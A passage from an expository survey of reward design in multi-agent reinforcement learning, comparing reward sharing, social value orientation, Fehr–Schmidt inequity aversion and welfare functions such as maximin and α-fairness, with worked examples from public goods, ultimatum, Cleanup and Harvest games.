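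All of these games have a cooperative equilibrium, in which a selfish agent does best by cooperating as long as the others do. The public goods game has none, so even when a prosocial agent gives its tokens, giving is still not worthwhile for a selfish neighbour. Peysakhovich and Lerer themselves warned that partners may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

### Social value orientation

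Social value orientation is social psychologists' term for how a person tends to divide resources between themselves and others. If a reward puts weight a on an agent's own payoff and weight b on the average payoff of the others, we can express the orientation as the angle whose tangent is b/a. At 0° the agent counts only its own payoff, at 45° it gives the two equal weight, and at 90° it counts only the others. Full reward sharing, which gives every agent the group's mean payoff, is 45° for two agents but about 72° for four, because each agent's own payoff then has only a quarter of the weight.

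McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned the angle into a target. Their method computes the angle whose tangent is the others' average payoff divided by the agent's own, and then subtracts a penalty for missing the target:

designed rewardᵢ = payoffᵢ − k × |target angle − observed angle|

The constant k sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty differs from a plain mixture because the observed angle depends only on the proportions of the rewards, not their amounts. In the public goods game, the angle is 45° whether all four agents give or all four keep.

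If an agent with a target of 45° keeps while the others give, it gets 22, the others get 12 each, and its angle falls to 28.6°. Keeping gains it 6 but misses the target by 16.4°, so giving is the better choice if k is above 0.37 per degree. If the agent gives while the others keep, it gets 4, the others get 14 each, and its angle rises to 74.1°. It loses 6 and moves away from its target, so everyone keeping is still an equilibrium. With a target of 90°, giving brings the agent closer to its target in both cases.

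McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with apples in separate patches. Five agents drawn from the population played in each episode. In twelve populations per game, all agents within a population had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In another 80 populations, the targets varied around a mean between 15° and 75°. The results below include the total return and the equality score.

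| Targets | HarvestPatch, total | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations with a target of 45° earned almost nothing in Cleanup, which fits the example, because an agent that starts cleaning alone moves away from an equal split. Populations with a target of 90° earned much more in total, but a few agents came to specialise in eating apples and collected most of them. Some agents had to eat the apples even though all were trained to leave them to the others.

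The mixed populations with a mean of 75° avoided much of this inequality and had by far the highest total in Cleanup. In the two populations McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets removed more waste from the river and more often spared the last apple in a patch. They also went to clean while apples were still in view, before the shortage began.

McKee and colleagues attributed these results to the variety of targets, but the milder average may have mattered more. Their experiments don't rule this out, because they trained no populations in which every agent had a target of 75°. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and mixed populations, mixing made little difference to the totals. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the mean target was high, but there was no significant effect of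 this kind in Cleanup.

A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), found that mixed orientations produced varied behaviour in several kinds of dilemma. Agents trained to respond to that variety coped better with unfamiliar partners in some situations. Mixed populations are therefore useful for training even if the variety does little to raise the group's total reward.

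### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the most prominent system to use reward sharing. It is a team of five agents that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. Some rewards, such as the one for winning, went to the whole team, while others, such as those for collecting gold or staying alive, went to a single agent. A weight called team spirit then mixed each agent's reward with the team's mean, in the same way as w above.

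Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, since only the team's success counts, but they started lower and raised it to 1 during training. Early on, agents are still learning to move and fight, and a reward that depends on four teammates is a poor measure of how well an agent does either.

A smaller experiment supports starting with a low team spirit. Berner and colleagues compared fixed values of team spirit on a skill scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. Up to a score of about 125, agents learned fastest with a team spirit of 0. At 150 and 175, a value of 0.5 was best. They expected 1 to be best later but did not test it. They also tried choosing team spirit at random for each game, but soon stopped because it did not seem to help.

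OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, though the match cannot show how much team spirit contributed. The system provides little evidence about fairness, because its five agents shared one goal and it made no difference which of them held the gold. The rewards also subtracted the opposing team's average, so the agents' consideration extended only to their own team.

### The lazy-agent problem

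OpenAI Five started with a low weight on the shared reward because teammates add noise to it. If its teammates do well, an agent's reward rises even when it does nothing, so it may never learn to contribute. This failure of credit assignment is called the lazy-agent problem.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports experiments, first published in 2022, in which pairs of agents played a harder version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed. When both agents received the mean reward, all ten runs ended with one agent cleaning and the other only collecting apples. Pairs whose reward combined sharing with a preference for equal returns did about the same amount of cleaning, but both agents took part in nine of ten runs. The pairs on the mean reward collected 42% less than these pairs, but still half as much again as selfish pairs,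 even though one agent did no cleaning.

One reply is to share less, or to start with a low weight and raise it, as OpenAI Five did. This works if the skills an agent learns for itself are also useful to the group. In the public goods game they are not, because an agent trained with w below 0.8 learns to keep its tokens. A weight slightly above 0.8 also produces a weaker signal than full sharing, because the agent's private loss from contributing nearly cancels the group's gain, while the other agents' choices still add noise. At w = 0.9, an agent's own token changes its designed reward by 0.075, while a token from any other agent changes it by 0.175. If all four contribute at random, the agent's own choices account for 6% of the variance in its reward, compared with 25% at w = 1.

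Partial sharing may work better in Harvest, because picking an apple from a full patch benefits the agent without harming the group. In Willis and colleagues' 2025 tests, partial sharing outperformed an equal split in Harvest.

A more direct reply is to keep the shared goal but work out each agent's contribution to it. In the public goods game, we can compare the group's total when an agent gives all its tokens with the total if it had kept them and the others had acted the same way. The difference is 6 whether the others all give (64 − 58) or all keep (46 − 40), so the noise from their choices disappears. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, pointed out that simply mixing rewards leaves the credit problem unsolved. They trained two estimators for each agent, one for its own future reward and one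 for the group's welfare, and used a similar counterfactual comparison for the second. The agent then maximised a mixture of the two. The drawback is that such an estimator has to see what all the agents do during training.

Dong and colleagues (2025) put the sharing in a common policy instead of in each agent's reward. The common policy learns from the average payoff, while each agent learns from its own. Only agents that join the scheme are penalised, according to how far their policy is from the common one. In a second version, agents swap policy settings or proposed updates within small local groups instead of using a central policy. Agents that opted out earned less for themselves, which gives owners some reason to have their agents join. But selfish learners reached similar totals, so the results do not show that sharing was needed in those tasks.

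The lazy-agent problem is therefore more a drawback of full sharing than a reason to reject it. In both of the environments that Guo and colleagues rebuilt in 2025, agents trained with current algorithms did far better when rewarded for the group's total than when rewarded only for their own results.

### Indifference to who gets the reward

Even perfect credit assignment would not make a shared reward sensitive to distribution. At w = 1, a payoff of 64 for one agent and nothing for the other three gives every agent a designed reward of 16, the same as an equal split. At a lower weight, an agent that hands a token to a poorer neighbour leaves the mean unchanged and lowers its own payoff by 1, so its designed reward falls by 1 − w. A shared reward can give agents a reason to avoid waste, but it does not give them a reason to even out their payoffs at any weight up to 1.

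Agents trained on a shared reward have also ended up with unequal outcomes. In the two-agent Cleanup experiments, training on the mean reward raised the total, but equality was only 0.06, compared with 0.34 between selfish agents. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2022), a capture brought the same shared reward of 50 points whoever made it, so nothing in training discouraged the pursuit teams from steering their captures towards one member.

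Supporters of sharing can reply that the distribution often doesn't matter. If one owner runs all the agents, the owner can pool what they collect, and having one agent specialise in cleaning is no more unfair than having a goalkeeper who never scores. In other cases, such as the public goods game, the fair outcome is also the most productive one, so maximising the total is enough. Neither reply works when the agents serve different people and the best total requires unequal roles, because the person whose agent cleans the river gets few apples and has no claim on the rest.

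The designer can also change what the agents share. Ivanov and colleagues let the group term be either the sum of all rewards or the smallest reward. If it is the smallest, the split of 64 and three zeros scores 0 and the equal split scores 16, so the agents have a reason to prefer equality. They measured both the apples collected and the Gini index in Harvest, and reported a trade-off between group performance and fairness. A designer could instead keep the group's mean in the reward and add a penalty for unequal payoffs.

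## The case for penalising gaps between agents

A fully shared reward is the same whether four agents split a payoff of 64 evenly or one of them takes it all. A designer who wants agents to prefer the even split can make them inequity-averse by subtracting a penalty for gaps between an agent's payoff and those of the others. Unlike a fully prosocial agent, an agent that loses reward by falling behind will not keep giving to neighbours that give nothing. The penalty also applies as soon as one agent takes more than the rest, long before the group runs out of apples.

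### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

The usual formula comes from experimental economics. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed it to explain why people share money in some games and act selfishly in others. As a designed reward for agent i in a group of n, it reads

uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here x is a payoff, and both sums run over all the other agents j. The first adds up how far others are ahead of agent i, and the second how far agent i is ahead of others, so gaps between two other agents do not count. The constant α sets the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. Dividing by n − 1 turns the sums into averages, so the penalties do not grow with the size of the group.

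Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, because people in experiments mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assumed that 0 ≤ β < 1.

In the public goods game, a lone keeper gets 22 and the three givers get 12 each. The keeper is 10 ahead of each giver, so its designed reward is 22 − 10β. Each giver is 10 behind the keeper and level with the other two givers, so its designed reward is 12 − 3.33α. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the keeper's reward falls to 19 and each giver's to 10.

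Unlike a shared reward, this formula can give an agent a reason to hand over part of its payoff. If an agent is ahead of the three others and passes one token to one of them, it loses 1, but its lead over the recipient shrinks by 2 and its lead over each of the other two by 1. Its average lead therefore falls by 4/3, so the gift raises its reward under the formula if β is above 0.75.

### What people refuse in the ultimatum game

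Much of the evidence for the formula comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

Suppose the proposer offers a share s of less than half. The proposer would keep 1 − s, leaving the responder 1 − 2s behind. Refusing leaves both with nothing, so there is no gap and the responder's utility is zero. An inequity-averse responder therefore accepts only if

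s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.6, the smallest acceptable share is 27%. It rises to a third at α = 1 and 44% at α = 4, and approaches half as α grows. If β is above 0.5, the proposer offers half voluntarily, because every dollar it gives away narrows its lead by two dollars. If β is lower and the proposer knows the responder's α, it offers the smallest share the responder will accept.

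People behave more like agents penalised for gaps than like selfish players. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, in *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (2008), cite a review of many ultimatum game experiments, in which proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers from several countries and found that 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum, while only about 4% were below 20%. Most offers were still between 40% and 50% when Indonesian players divided a sum worth three months' income.

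The 27% threshold is the least that one kind of responder accepts, whereas the 40% average is what proposers choose to offer. A proposer who doesn't know the responder's α has reason to offer more than the minimum. To fit the data, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. Against this population, even a selfish proposer does best by offering a third, which nine in ten responders accept. With their assumed values of β, the model predicts an average offer of 43%, close to the real one, but it also predicts that responders refuse only about 3% of offers, far fewer than the observed 16%.

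Part of the explanation may be that people also judge intentions. According to the survey by de Jong and colleagues, responders were much less likely to refuse a 20% share when the proposer's only alternative was to give away 80%. The payoffs were the same as in an ordinary 20% offer, so no value of α can account for the difference. De Jong and colleagues also asked 160 people about imaginary sums, and the average offer fell from about 45% of €10 to about 25% of €100,000. The formula also cannot represent one person having a stronger claim than another. These objections matter most for agents that bargain with people. A designer who only wants software agents to share can choose α and β for the behaviour they produce.

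### Agents trained on the formula

Computer scientists often call an agent with this utility Homo Egualis. In 2002, such agents learned to balance loads in a job-scheduling game that had several equilibria, each favouring a different player. They evened out their payoffs by taking turns among these equilibria and occasionally telling one another how well they had done. When the jobs were small, they found a good way to spread their choices without communicating.

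De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, made the formula itself the signal from which agents learn. Each learning agent followed the same steps:

1. It keeps a bell curve over the amounts it might demand, and tries both the curve's mean and a random draw from the curve.
2. The rules of the game turn the agents' demands into payoffs, and the Fehr–Schmidt formula turns the payoffs into utilities. If refusals are possible and any agent's utility is negative, everyone gets zero.
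3. The agent moves the mean towards the demand that brought the higher utility.
4. It widens the curve if a distant draw did well or a nearby one did badly, and otherwise narrows it.

The agents divided 100 units in each round, for 10,000 rounds, in 1,000 runs. They usually had α = 0.6 and β = 0.3. In the ultimatum game, the responder followed a fixed rule and only the proposer learned. In versions with more agents, all but the last took a portion in turn, and the last got what was left.

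| Ultimatum game | Average payoffs |
|---|---|
| Two agents, no refusals, β = 0.3 | 100 and 0 |
| Two agents, no refusals, β = 0.7 | 50.1 and 49.9 |
| Two agents, refusals possible, β = 0.3 | 72.3 and 27.7 |
| Three agents, refusals possible, β = 0.3 | 41, 41 and 18 |
| Four agents, refusals possible, β = 0.3 | 29, 29, 29 and 13 |

The two-agent results closely match the theory. With β = 0.7 the proposer shared equally even when the responder could not refuse, while with β = 0.3 it took everything unless the responder could refuse. In the larger games, the worst-off agent needs a share of at least α/(αn + n − 1) to accept the split, which is 15.8% for three agents and 11.1% for four. The last agent got only slightly more than this minimum.

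The possibility of refusal made learning harder, because a proposer's utility is highest just below the demand that leaves everyone with nothing. De Jong and colleagues limited how far the mean could move at once. They also had an agent treat its lower demand as the better one whenever both of its demands brought nothing. They tested these changes in a bargaining game where two agents name their demands simultaneously and get nothing if the demands total more than 100. The original method failed to keep a valid division throughout training in any run. With the changes, all runs succeeded, and each agent got 48.2 on average. With 100 agents, they also had to cut the learning rate to a tenth.

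De Jong and colleagues described these results as human solutions, but the trained proposer left its partner 27.7 units, while people offer 40% on average. A proposer with complete information and a low β would have to offer 40% only if the responder's α reached 2. Every run in the table started from an equal split. Other starting points gave similar results as long as every agent accepted the first division, but agents that started with a refused division had nothing useful to learn from. The experiments are good evidence that agents can learn from the formula, but weaker evidence that they will then share as people do.

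### Many equilibria in the public goods game

In the public goods game, inequity aversion can make giving worthwhile, but only if the others also give. Suppose the other three agents give all their tokens. If the fourth keeps one token, its payoff rises by 0.6 and the payoffs of the others fall by 0.4 each. This puts it 1 ahead of each of them, which incurs a penalty of β, so it gains nothing by keeping the token if β is at least 0.6. If all four agents have such a β, it is an equilibrium for all of them to give everything, but a single selfish agent is enough to make the others stop giving.

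It is also still an equilibrium for all agents to keep all their tokens. If one agent gives a token while the rest keep theirs, it loses 0.6 and falls 1 behind each of them, so its designed reward falls by 0.6 + α. A higher α makes this wasteful outcome more stable. The same reasoning applies to every equal contribution in between. For example, if all four agents give 5 tokens, each gets 13. An agent that gives more falls behind the others, and one that gives less is penalised for getting ahead.

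Reward sharing with w above 0.8 removes the wasteful equilibrium, but an agent then continues to give even when it gets only 4 and the others get 14 each. An agent with a high β and a positive α would keep its tokens in that situation, which protects it but can also prevent cooperation from starting.

Learners that begin with unequal contributions may also drift towards low ones. If an agent is ahead of k of the three others and behind the rest, one more contributed token changes its designed reward by

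−0.6 + β × k/3 − α × (3 − k)/3

When k is 3, the agent has given the least and gains from giving more if β is above 0.6. When k is 2 or less, it loses by giving more for all the values that Fehr and Schmidt allow. The three agents that have given more therefore all gain by giving less. The lowest contributor gains at most 0.4 from another token, so its incentive to catch up is weak.

A penalty for being behind becomes more useful when agents can fine each other. In Cleanup and Harvest, a fine reduces the fining agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. At that ratio in the public goods game, a giver could fine a lone keeper 10.2 while losing 0.2 itself. Both would end with 11.8, so the keeper would have done better to give and get 16. The fine also raises the giver's designed reward if its α is above about 0.06, which makes the threat credible. Fehr and Schmidt proved that one such enforcer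 can support an equilibrium where everyone gives all their tokens, if its β is high enough that it gives its own.

People cooperate far more when they can punish one another. Across the experiments without punishment that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of 1,042 players gave nothing in the final round. Their model predicts this failure, because in the population they assumed, only about 3% of random groups of four would consist entirely of people with a high β. In an experiment with punishment, which had the same four players and return of 0.4 per token as the running example, about 80% of players gave everything in the final round. The model predicts that 61% of groups could sustain full cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt called this a crude test, but they had chosen the population to fit ultimatum games rather than these results.

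Inequity aversion has little effect when no single agent can close a gap. In one market game, nine players each offer a share of a sum to a tenth, who accepts or rejects the highest offer. No bidder can prevent someone from ending up ahead, so each gains by outbidding the rest. Fehr and Schmidt proved that the tenth player gets everything for all allowed values of α and β. People in four countries reached this outcome after five or six rounds. Adding the penalty to every agent's reward therefore doesn't guarantee more even payoffs.

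### Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

Agents in a grid world pick apples at different moments, so comparing their payoffs at a single step would make an agent seem far ahead whenever it happened to be the one eating. Hughes and colleagues solved this in 2018 by giving each agent a trace, a running total of its payoffs that fades with time:

traceⱼ(t) = γλ × traceⱼ(t − 1) + payoffⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another constant that controls how quickly the trace fades. An agent's designed reward at each step was its payoff at that step minus the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties, calculated from gaps between traces instead of payoffs. Each agent could also see all five agents' traces. After trying a range of values, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values penalise being behind a hundred times as heavily as being ahead by the same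 amount, which follows the human pattern but greatly exaggerates it.

They tested the two forms of aversion separately, with these results compared with selfish agents:

| Penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| For being ahead (β) | Much higher total; two of the five agents regularly cleaned | Slightly higher total |
| For being behind (α) | No improvement in cooperation | Much higher total, even with one averse agent, but heavy losses to fines |

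Hughes and colleagues explained the difference by what each penalty encourages an agent to do. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, because the others then have more apples to eat. An agent that is behind can fine the others, but this does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples alone. The penalty for being ahead gives only a noisy signal there, because its size depends on a quickly changing pattern of apples. An agent that is behind can fine others soon after they overharvest.

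In a further test, delaying the penalties removed the benefit of the penalty for being ahead in Cleanup, and agents that were averse to being behind no longer policed Harvest effectively. This supports the idea that the penalties help with credit assignment by acting as an early warning. If they worked only by changing which outcomes agents preferred, a delay should have made much less difference.

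One reviewer of *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* asked why a designer who controls every agent wouldn't simply train them on their joint reward. The reviewer also suggested that if the designer controls only some of the agents, aversion to being ahead might make those agents easy to exploit, a problem Hughes and colleagues acknowledged. The question about joint reward has become more pressing since Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that agents trained on the group's total did well in both worlds. One answer is that a joint reward is the same however the agents divide the apples. Another reviewer doubted that Hughes and colleagues' results would extend beyond the chosen games.

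### Why β = 0.05 is not a weak penalty

The β of 0.05 in the grid worlds is not comparable to the 0.6 that agents need in the public goods game. An agent in the grid worlds is penalised for the same gap at every step while the traces fade, rather than once as in the one-shot game.

Suppose an agent that is ahead of all the others picks another apple. This adds 1 to its lead at that step, γλ at the next, (γλ)² at the one after, and so on. If the agent stays ahead, the apple's total penalty is

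β × (1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …) = β / (1 − γλ)

With β = 0.05, the total would be 0.5 at γλ = 0.9 and 2.5 at γλ = 0.98. The agent discounts later penalties, which lowers these totals somewhat, but the penalty for one apple can still exceed the apple's value. The 0.6 threshold also depends on the payoffs of the public goods game. A designer therefore cannot reuse a value of β in another game without checking how fast the traces fade and how each action affects the other agents.

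The penalty for being behind is large even in a single step. With α = 5, an agent that is 10 behind one neighbour and level with the other three loses 5 × 10/4 = 12.5. If it fines that neighbour, it loses 1 and falls 1 behind the other three, which loses it another 3.75. But the fine takes 50 off the neighbour's trace, so the 12.5 penalty disappears and the agent is immediately better off. This would lead such agents to fine often.

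### Levelling down

An agent can narrow a gap by helping those behind it or by making those ahead of it worse off. Making others worse off without helping anyone is called levelling down. The Fehr–Schmidt formula rewards both ways of narrowing a gap.

If an agent that is ahead of everyone destroys one unit of its own payoff, it loses 1 but its penalty falls by β, so it gains when β is above 1. Fehr and Schmidt excluded such values because they thought it implausible that a person would throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead. A designer has to exclude them deliberately, and keeping β below 1 is not enough when an agent is penalised repeatedly for the same gap. Ignoring discounting, even a β of 0.05 makes a leading agent's total penalty for eating an apple larger than the apple's reward if γλ is above 0.95. Leaving the apple uneaten might be useful in Harvest, where it helps other apples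 grow, but could waste the apple where apples don't regrow.

A penalty for being behind can lead an agent to destroy reward at any positive α. In a game with two players, the one who is behind will give up 1 if doing so reduces the other's reward by at least (1 + α)/α. With α = 0.6, the other must lose at least 2.67, while with α = 5 a loss of 1.2 is enough. Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game is the extreme case, since both players end up with nothing.

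The public goods game has a similar problem. When three agents give and one keeps, each giver's designed reward is 12 − 3.33α, compared with 10 when everyone keeps. If α is above 0.6, a giver therefore prefers the outcome where everyone keeps, even though all four agents have lower payoffs in it.

One defence of levelling down is that the threat of it may be enough. In the two-agent bargaining game that de Jong and colleagues studied, the agents could refuse unequal divisions but never did. In Harvest, however, agents did punish each other, and a single hit there reduces the two agents' combined reward by the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues reported that agents averse to being behind lost huge amounts to fines. These agents ate more apples than selfish agents, but the fines offset a large part of the gain in the group's total reward. A designer could avoid these losses by setting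 α to zero and penalising only leads, but the agents would then lose their protection against neighbours that exploit them.

### Combining altruism with a preference for equality

Another option is a formula that favours equal payoffs but never rewards an agent for destroying them. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* by Wei and colleagues proposes one. The paper went online in July 2026, but its own text dates from 2022, so its comparisons are with methods of that time. For two agents, the designed return is

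u = (v × ownᵖ + (1 − v) × otherᵖ)^(1/p)

Here v is the weight on the agent's own return, and p, which Wei and colleagues write as ρ, sets how strongly the agent prefers equality. The value of p can be anything up to 1, and lower values mean a stronger preference.

An agent ignores inequality when ρ = 1, not when ρ = 0 as the paper states, because at ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum. Suppose v is 0.5. With ρ = 1, returns of 32 and 0 score 16, the same as an equal split of 16 each. With ρ = 0.2, the equal split still scores 16, but the unequal one scores only 1. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean, and the unequal split scores 0. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the lower return counts. The error does not affect the experiments, in which Wei and colleagues treat lower values of ρ as a stronger preference for fairness.

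An agent's score under this formula never falls when either agent's return rises, so it gains nothing by lowering its own return or by fining a richer neighbour just to reduce the neighbour's return. Wei and colleagues found that their agents tended not to punish free riders. They list this as a limitation, because punishment helps maintain cooperation among people, but not punishing also avoids the losses seen in Harvest.

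Negative returns cause a different problem. Wei and colleagues apply the formula separately to gains and losses, then subtract the second result from the first. With v = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, losses of 16 each score −16, while losses of 32 and 0 score −1, so the agent prefers the unequal outcome. This probably mattered little in their experiments, where agents soon stopped fining each other and their returns became positive, but it would matter in a system where agents mainly share out costs.

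The formula also differs from that of Hughes and colleagues because it compares the returns that agents collect from the present step onwards, rather than traces of the rewards they have already received. Wei and colleagues wanted agents to aim for a more equal future instead of reacting to past gaps.

They tested the method with pairs of agents in the harder Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts fail, using v = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. The equality scores below range from 0, when one agent has everything or does all the cleaning, to 1, when both have or do the same amount. The results are averages over ten runs.

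| Designed reward | Group reward per step | Equality of rewards | Cleaning actions per step | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Group's mean payoff | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Altruism and equality combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Inequity aversion alone made rewards more equal but hardly raised the total. Both agents cleaned in only two of the ten runs, and in one run neither did. Wei and colleagues found that inequity aversion mostly led the free rider to leave some apples for its partner rather than to clean the river. The totals varied widely between runs. When cleaning always worked, both agents took part in cleaning in three of ten runs with inequity aversion and six of ten with the combined reward.

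In Harvest, pairs with the combined reward collected 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for pairs rewarded with the mean, 0.49 for selfish pairs and 0.43 for inequity-averse pairs. This seems to contradict the earlier success of inequity aversion in Harvest, but Hughes and colleagues used five agents instead of two. Wei and colleagues also trained each method with only one random seed, so the ranking could partly reflect chance. Pairs with the combined reward also learned more slowly than the others. When an agent's actions have almost no effect on its partner's rewards, those rewards only add noise.

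Varying one setting at a time helped separate the effects of altruism and fairness. In Cleanup, agents cleaned more as the weight on their partner's return rose, but equality collapsed when they gave almost no weight to their own. Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 made rewards and cleaning more equal but did not significantly change the amount of cleaning. In Harvest with five agents, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference. Even at −10, the group's total fell from its early peak, while giving more weight to the partner's return in the two-agent game prevented the fall. In both worlds, concern for the other agents' returns preserved the supply of apples, and the preference for equality mainly affected how the work and the apples were shared.

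## The case for optimising a fairness measure for the whole team

In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the agents pursued different measures of the group's good, because each agent's weight v treated its own return differently from its partner's. A designer can instead score all the agents' returns together with a single formula, called a welfare function, and train every agent to raise that score. The agents' designed rewards then never conflict, just as with a fully shared reward, but the score can also depend on how the returns are divided among the agents.

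The welfare functions below, like the formula of Wei and colleagues, avoid levelling down, because they never rise when one agent's return falls and the others stay the same. The designer also decides only once, in a formula that anyone can inspect, how much weight to give a poor agent's gain relative to a rich agent's.

### Maximin, the generalised Gini function and α-fairness

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, require a welfare function to have three properties. Efficiency means its value rises if one agent gains and nobody loses. Impartiality means the value stays the same if two agents swap returns. Equity means the value rises if a richer agent passes some of its return to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. The sum of returns is efficient and impartial but not equitable, because a transfer leaves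 it unchanged.

Maximin scores a group by its lowest return alone, so it is not fully efficient.

The generalised Gini function takes every agent into account but gives the worse-off larger weights. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and computes

W = w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + … + wₙ × highest, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the public goods game scores 10 if everyone keeps, 13 if one agent keeps and three give, and 16 if everyone gives. The weights belong to positions in the ranking, so an agent's weight changes when it overtakes another.

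The third function, α-fairness, comes from research on dividing bandwidth among the users of a network. It passes each return x through a curve and adds up the results:

W = U(x₁) + U(x₂) + … + U(xₙ), where U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or ln x if α = 1

At α = 0, α-fairness is the plain sum of the returns. At α = 1 it is the sum of their logarithms, also called proportional fairness, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the returns. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of maximin. If v is 0.5, Wei and colleagues' formula ranks positive returns as α-fairness does with α = 1 − ρ, so their ρ of 0.2 corresponds to an α of 0.8.

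In this section, α means the curvature of the welfare function. The α in the Fehr–Schmidt formula is a different parameter, which sets the penalty for receiving less than others.

### Dividing ten work slots

Suppose a designer has ten work slots to divide between two agents. Agent A earns 3 per slot and agent B earns 1. If A gets s slots, the payoffs are 3s and 10 − s.

If A gets s of the ten slots, the payoffs are 3s for A and 10 − s for B. Their sum is 10 + 2s, which is highest when A gets every slot. With α = 1 (proportional fairness), the designer maximises ln(3s) + ln(10 − s), which gives each agent five slots and payoffs of 15 and 5. Moving one more slot to A would raise A's payoff by 20% and lower B's by 20%, and these changes roughly cancel out under proportional fairness. Maximin equalises the payoffs at 7.5, which requires giving A only 2.5 slots. Under α-fairness, the best split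 makes A's payoff 3^(1/α) times B's.

| Welfare function | Slots for A | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| α = 0.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| α = 1 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| α = 2 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 17.3 |
| α = 5 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 15.9 |
| Maximin | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Unlike the public goods game, this example has a price of fairness, since every step towards equality lowers the sum.

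The generalised Gini function behaves differently. Let w be the weight on the lower payoff and 1 − w the weight on the higher one. As long as B has less, moving a slot from A to B changes the score by

w × 1 − (1 − w) × 3 = 4w − 3

This is negative for every such slot if w is below 0.75 and positive if w is above it. The best split therefore jumps from 30 and 0 to 7.5 each as w passes 0.75. At exactly 0.75, those two splits and every split between them have a score of 7.5. A designer who wants something like 15 and 5 cannot get it here by adjusting w, because the score and the payoffs both change linearly. If each extra slot earned an agent less than the one before, intermediate weights could produce intermediate splits.

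α-fairness usually requires positive returns, because it takes logarithms or powers of them. Designers often add a constant to every return first, but a large constant changes what counts as fair. If the designer adds 10 to both payoffs before taking logarithms, the best split moves from 15 and 5 to 25 and 1.7. In Cleanup and Harvest, where fines can push returns below zero, the choice of constant could matter as much as the choice of α.

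### Turning the score into a training signal

Training nudges each agent's policy in whatever direction raises the score. For any smooth welfare function W, that direction combines the effects on all the agents' expected returns V:

gradient for agent i = Σ (marginal welfare of Vⱼ) × (effect of agent i's policy on Vⱼ)

The sum runs over every agent j, including i. The marginal welfare of a return is how much the score rises when that return rises by one unit.

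| Welfare function | Weight on agent j's return |
|---|---|
| Sum | 1 for every agent |
| α-fairness | 1 / Vⱼ^α |
| Generalised Gini | The weight for agent j's place in the ranking |
| Maximin | 1 for the poorest agent, 0 for the rest |

At payoffs of 15 and 5 with α = 1, the weights are 1/15 and 1/5, so a unit of payoff counts three times as much if it goes to the poorer agent. A slot also earns three times as much if it goes to A, so the two effects cancel and the split doesn't change. At α = 2, a unit would count nine times as much for the poorer agent, and training would give that agent more slots.

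Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, derived this rule for α = 1 in games with many steps. When all agents fully share the goal, training repeats the following steps:

1. The agents play, and each agent's rewards are kept separate.
2. A learned estimator for each agent predicts its expected return. It also helps estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out for that agent than expected.
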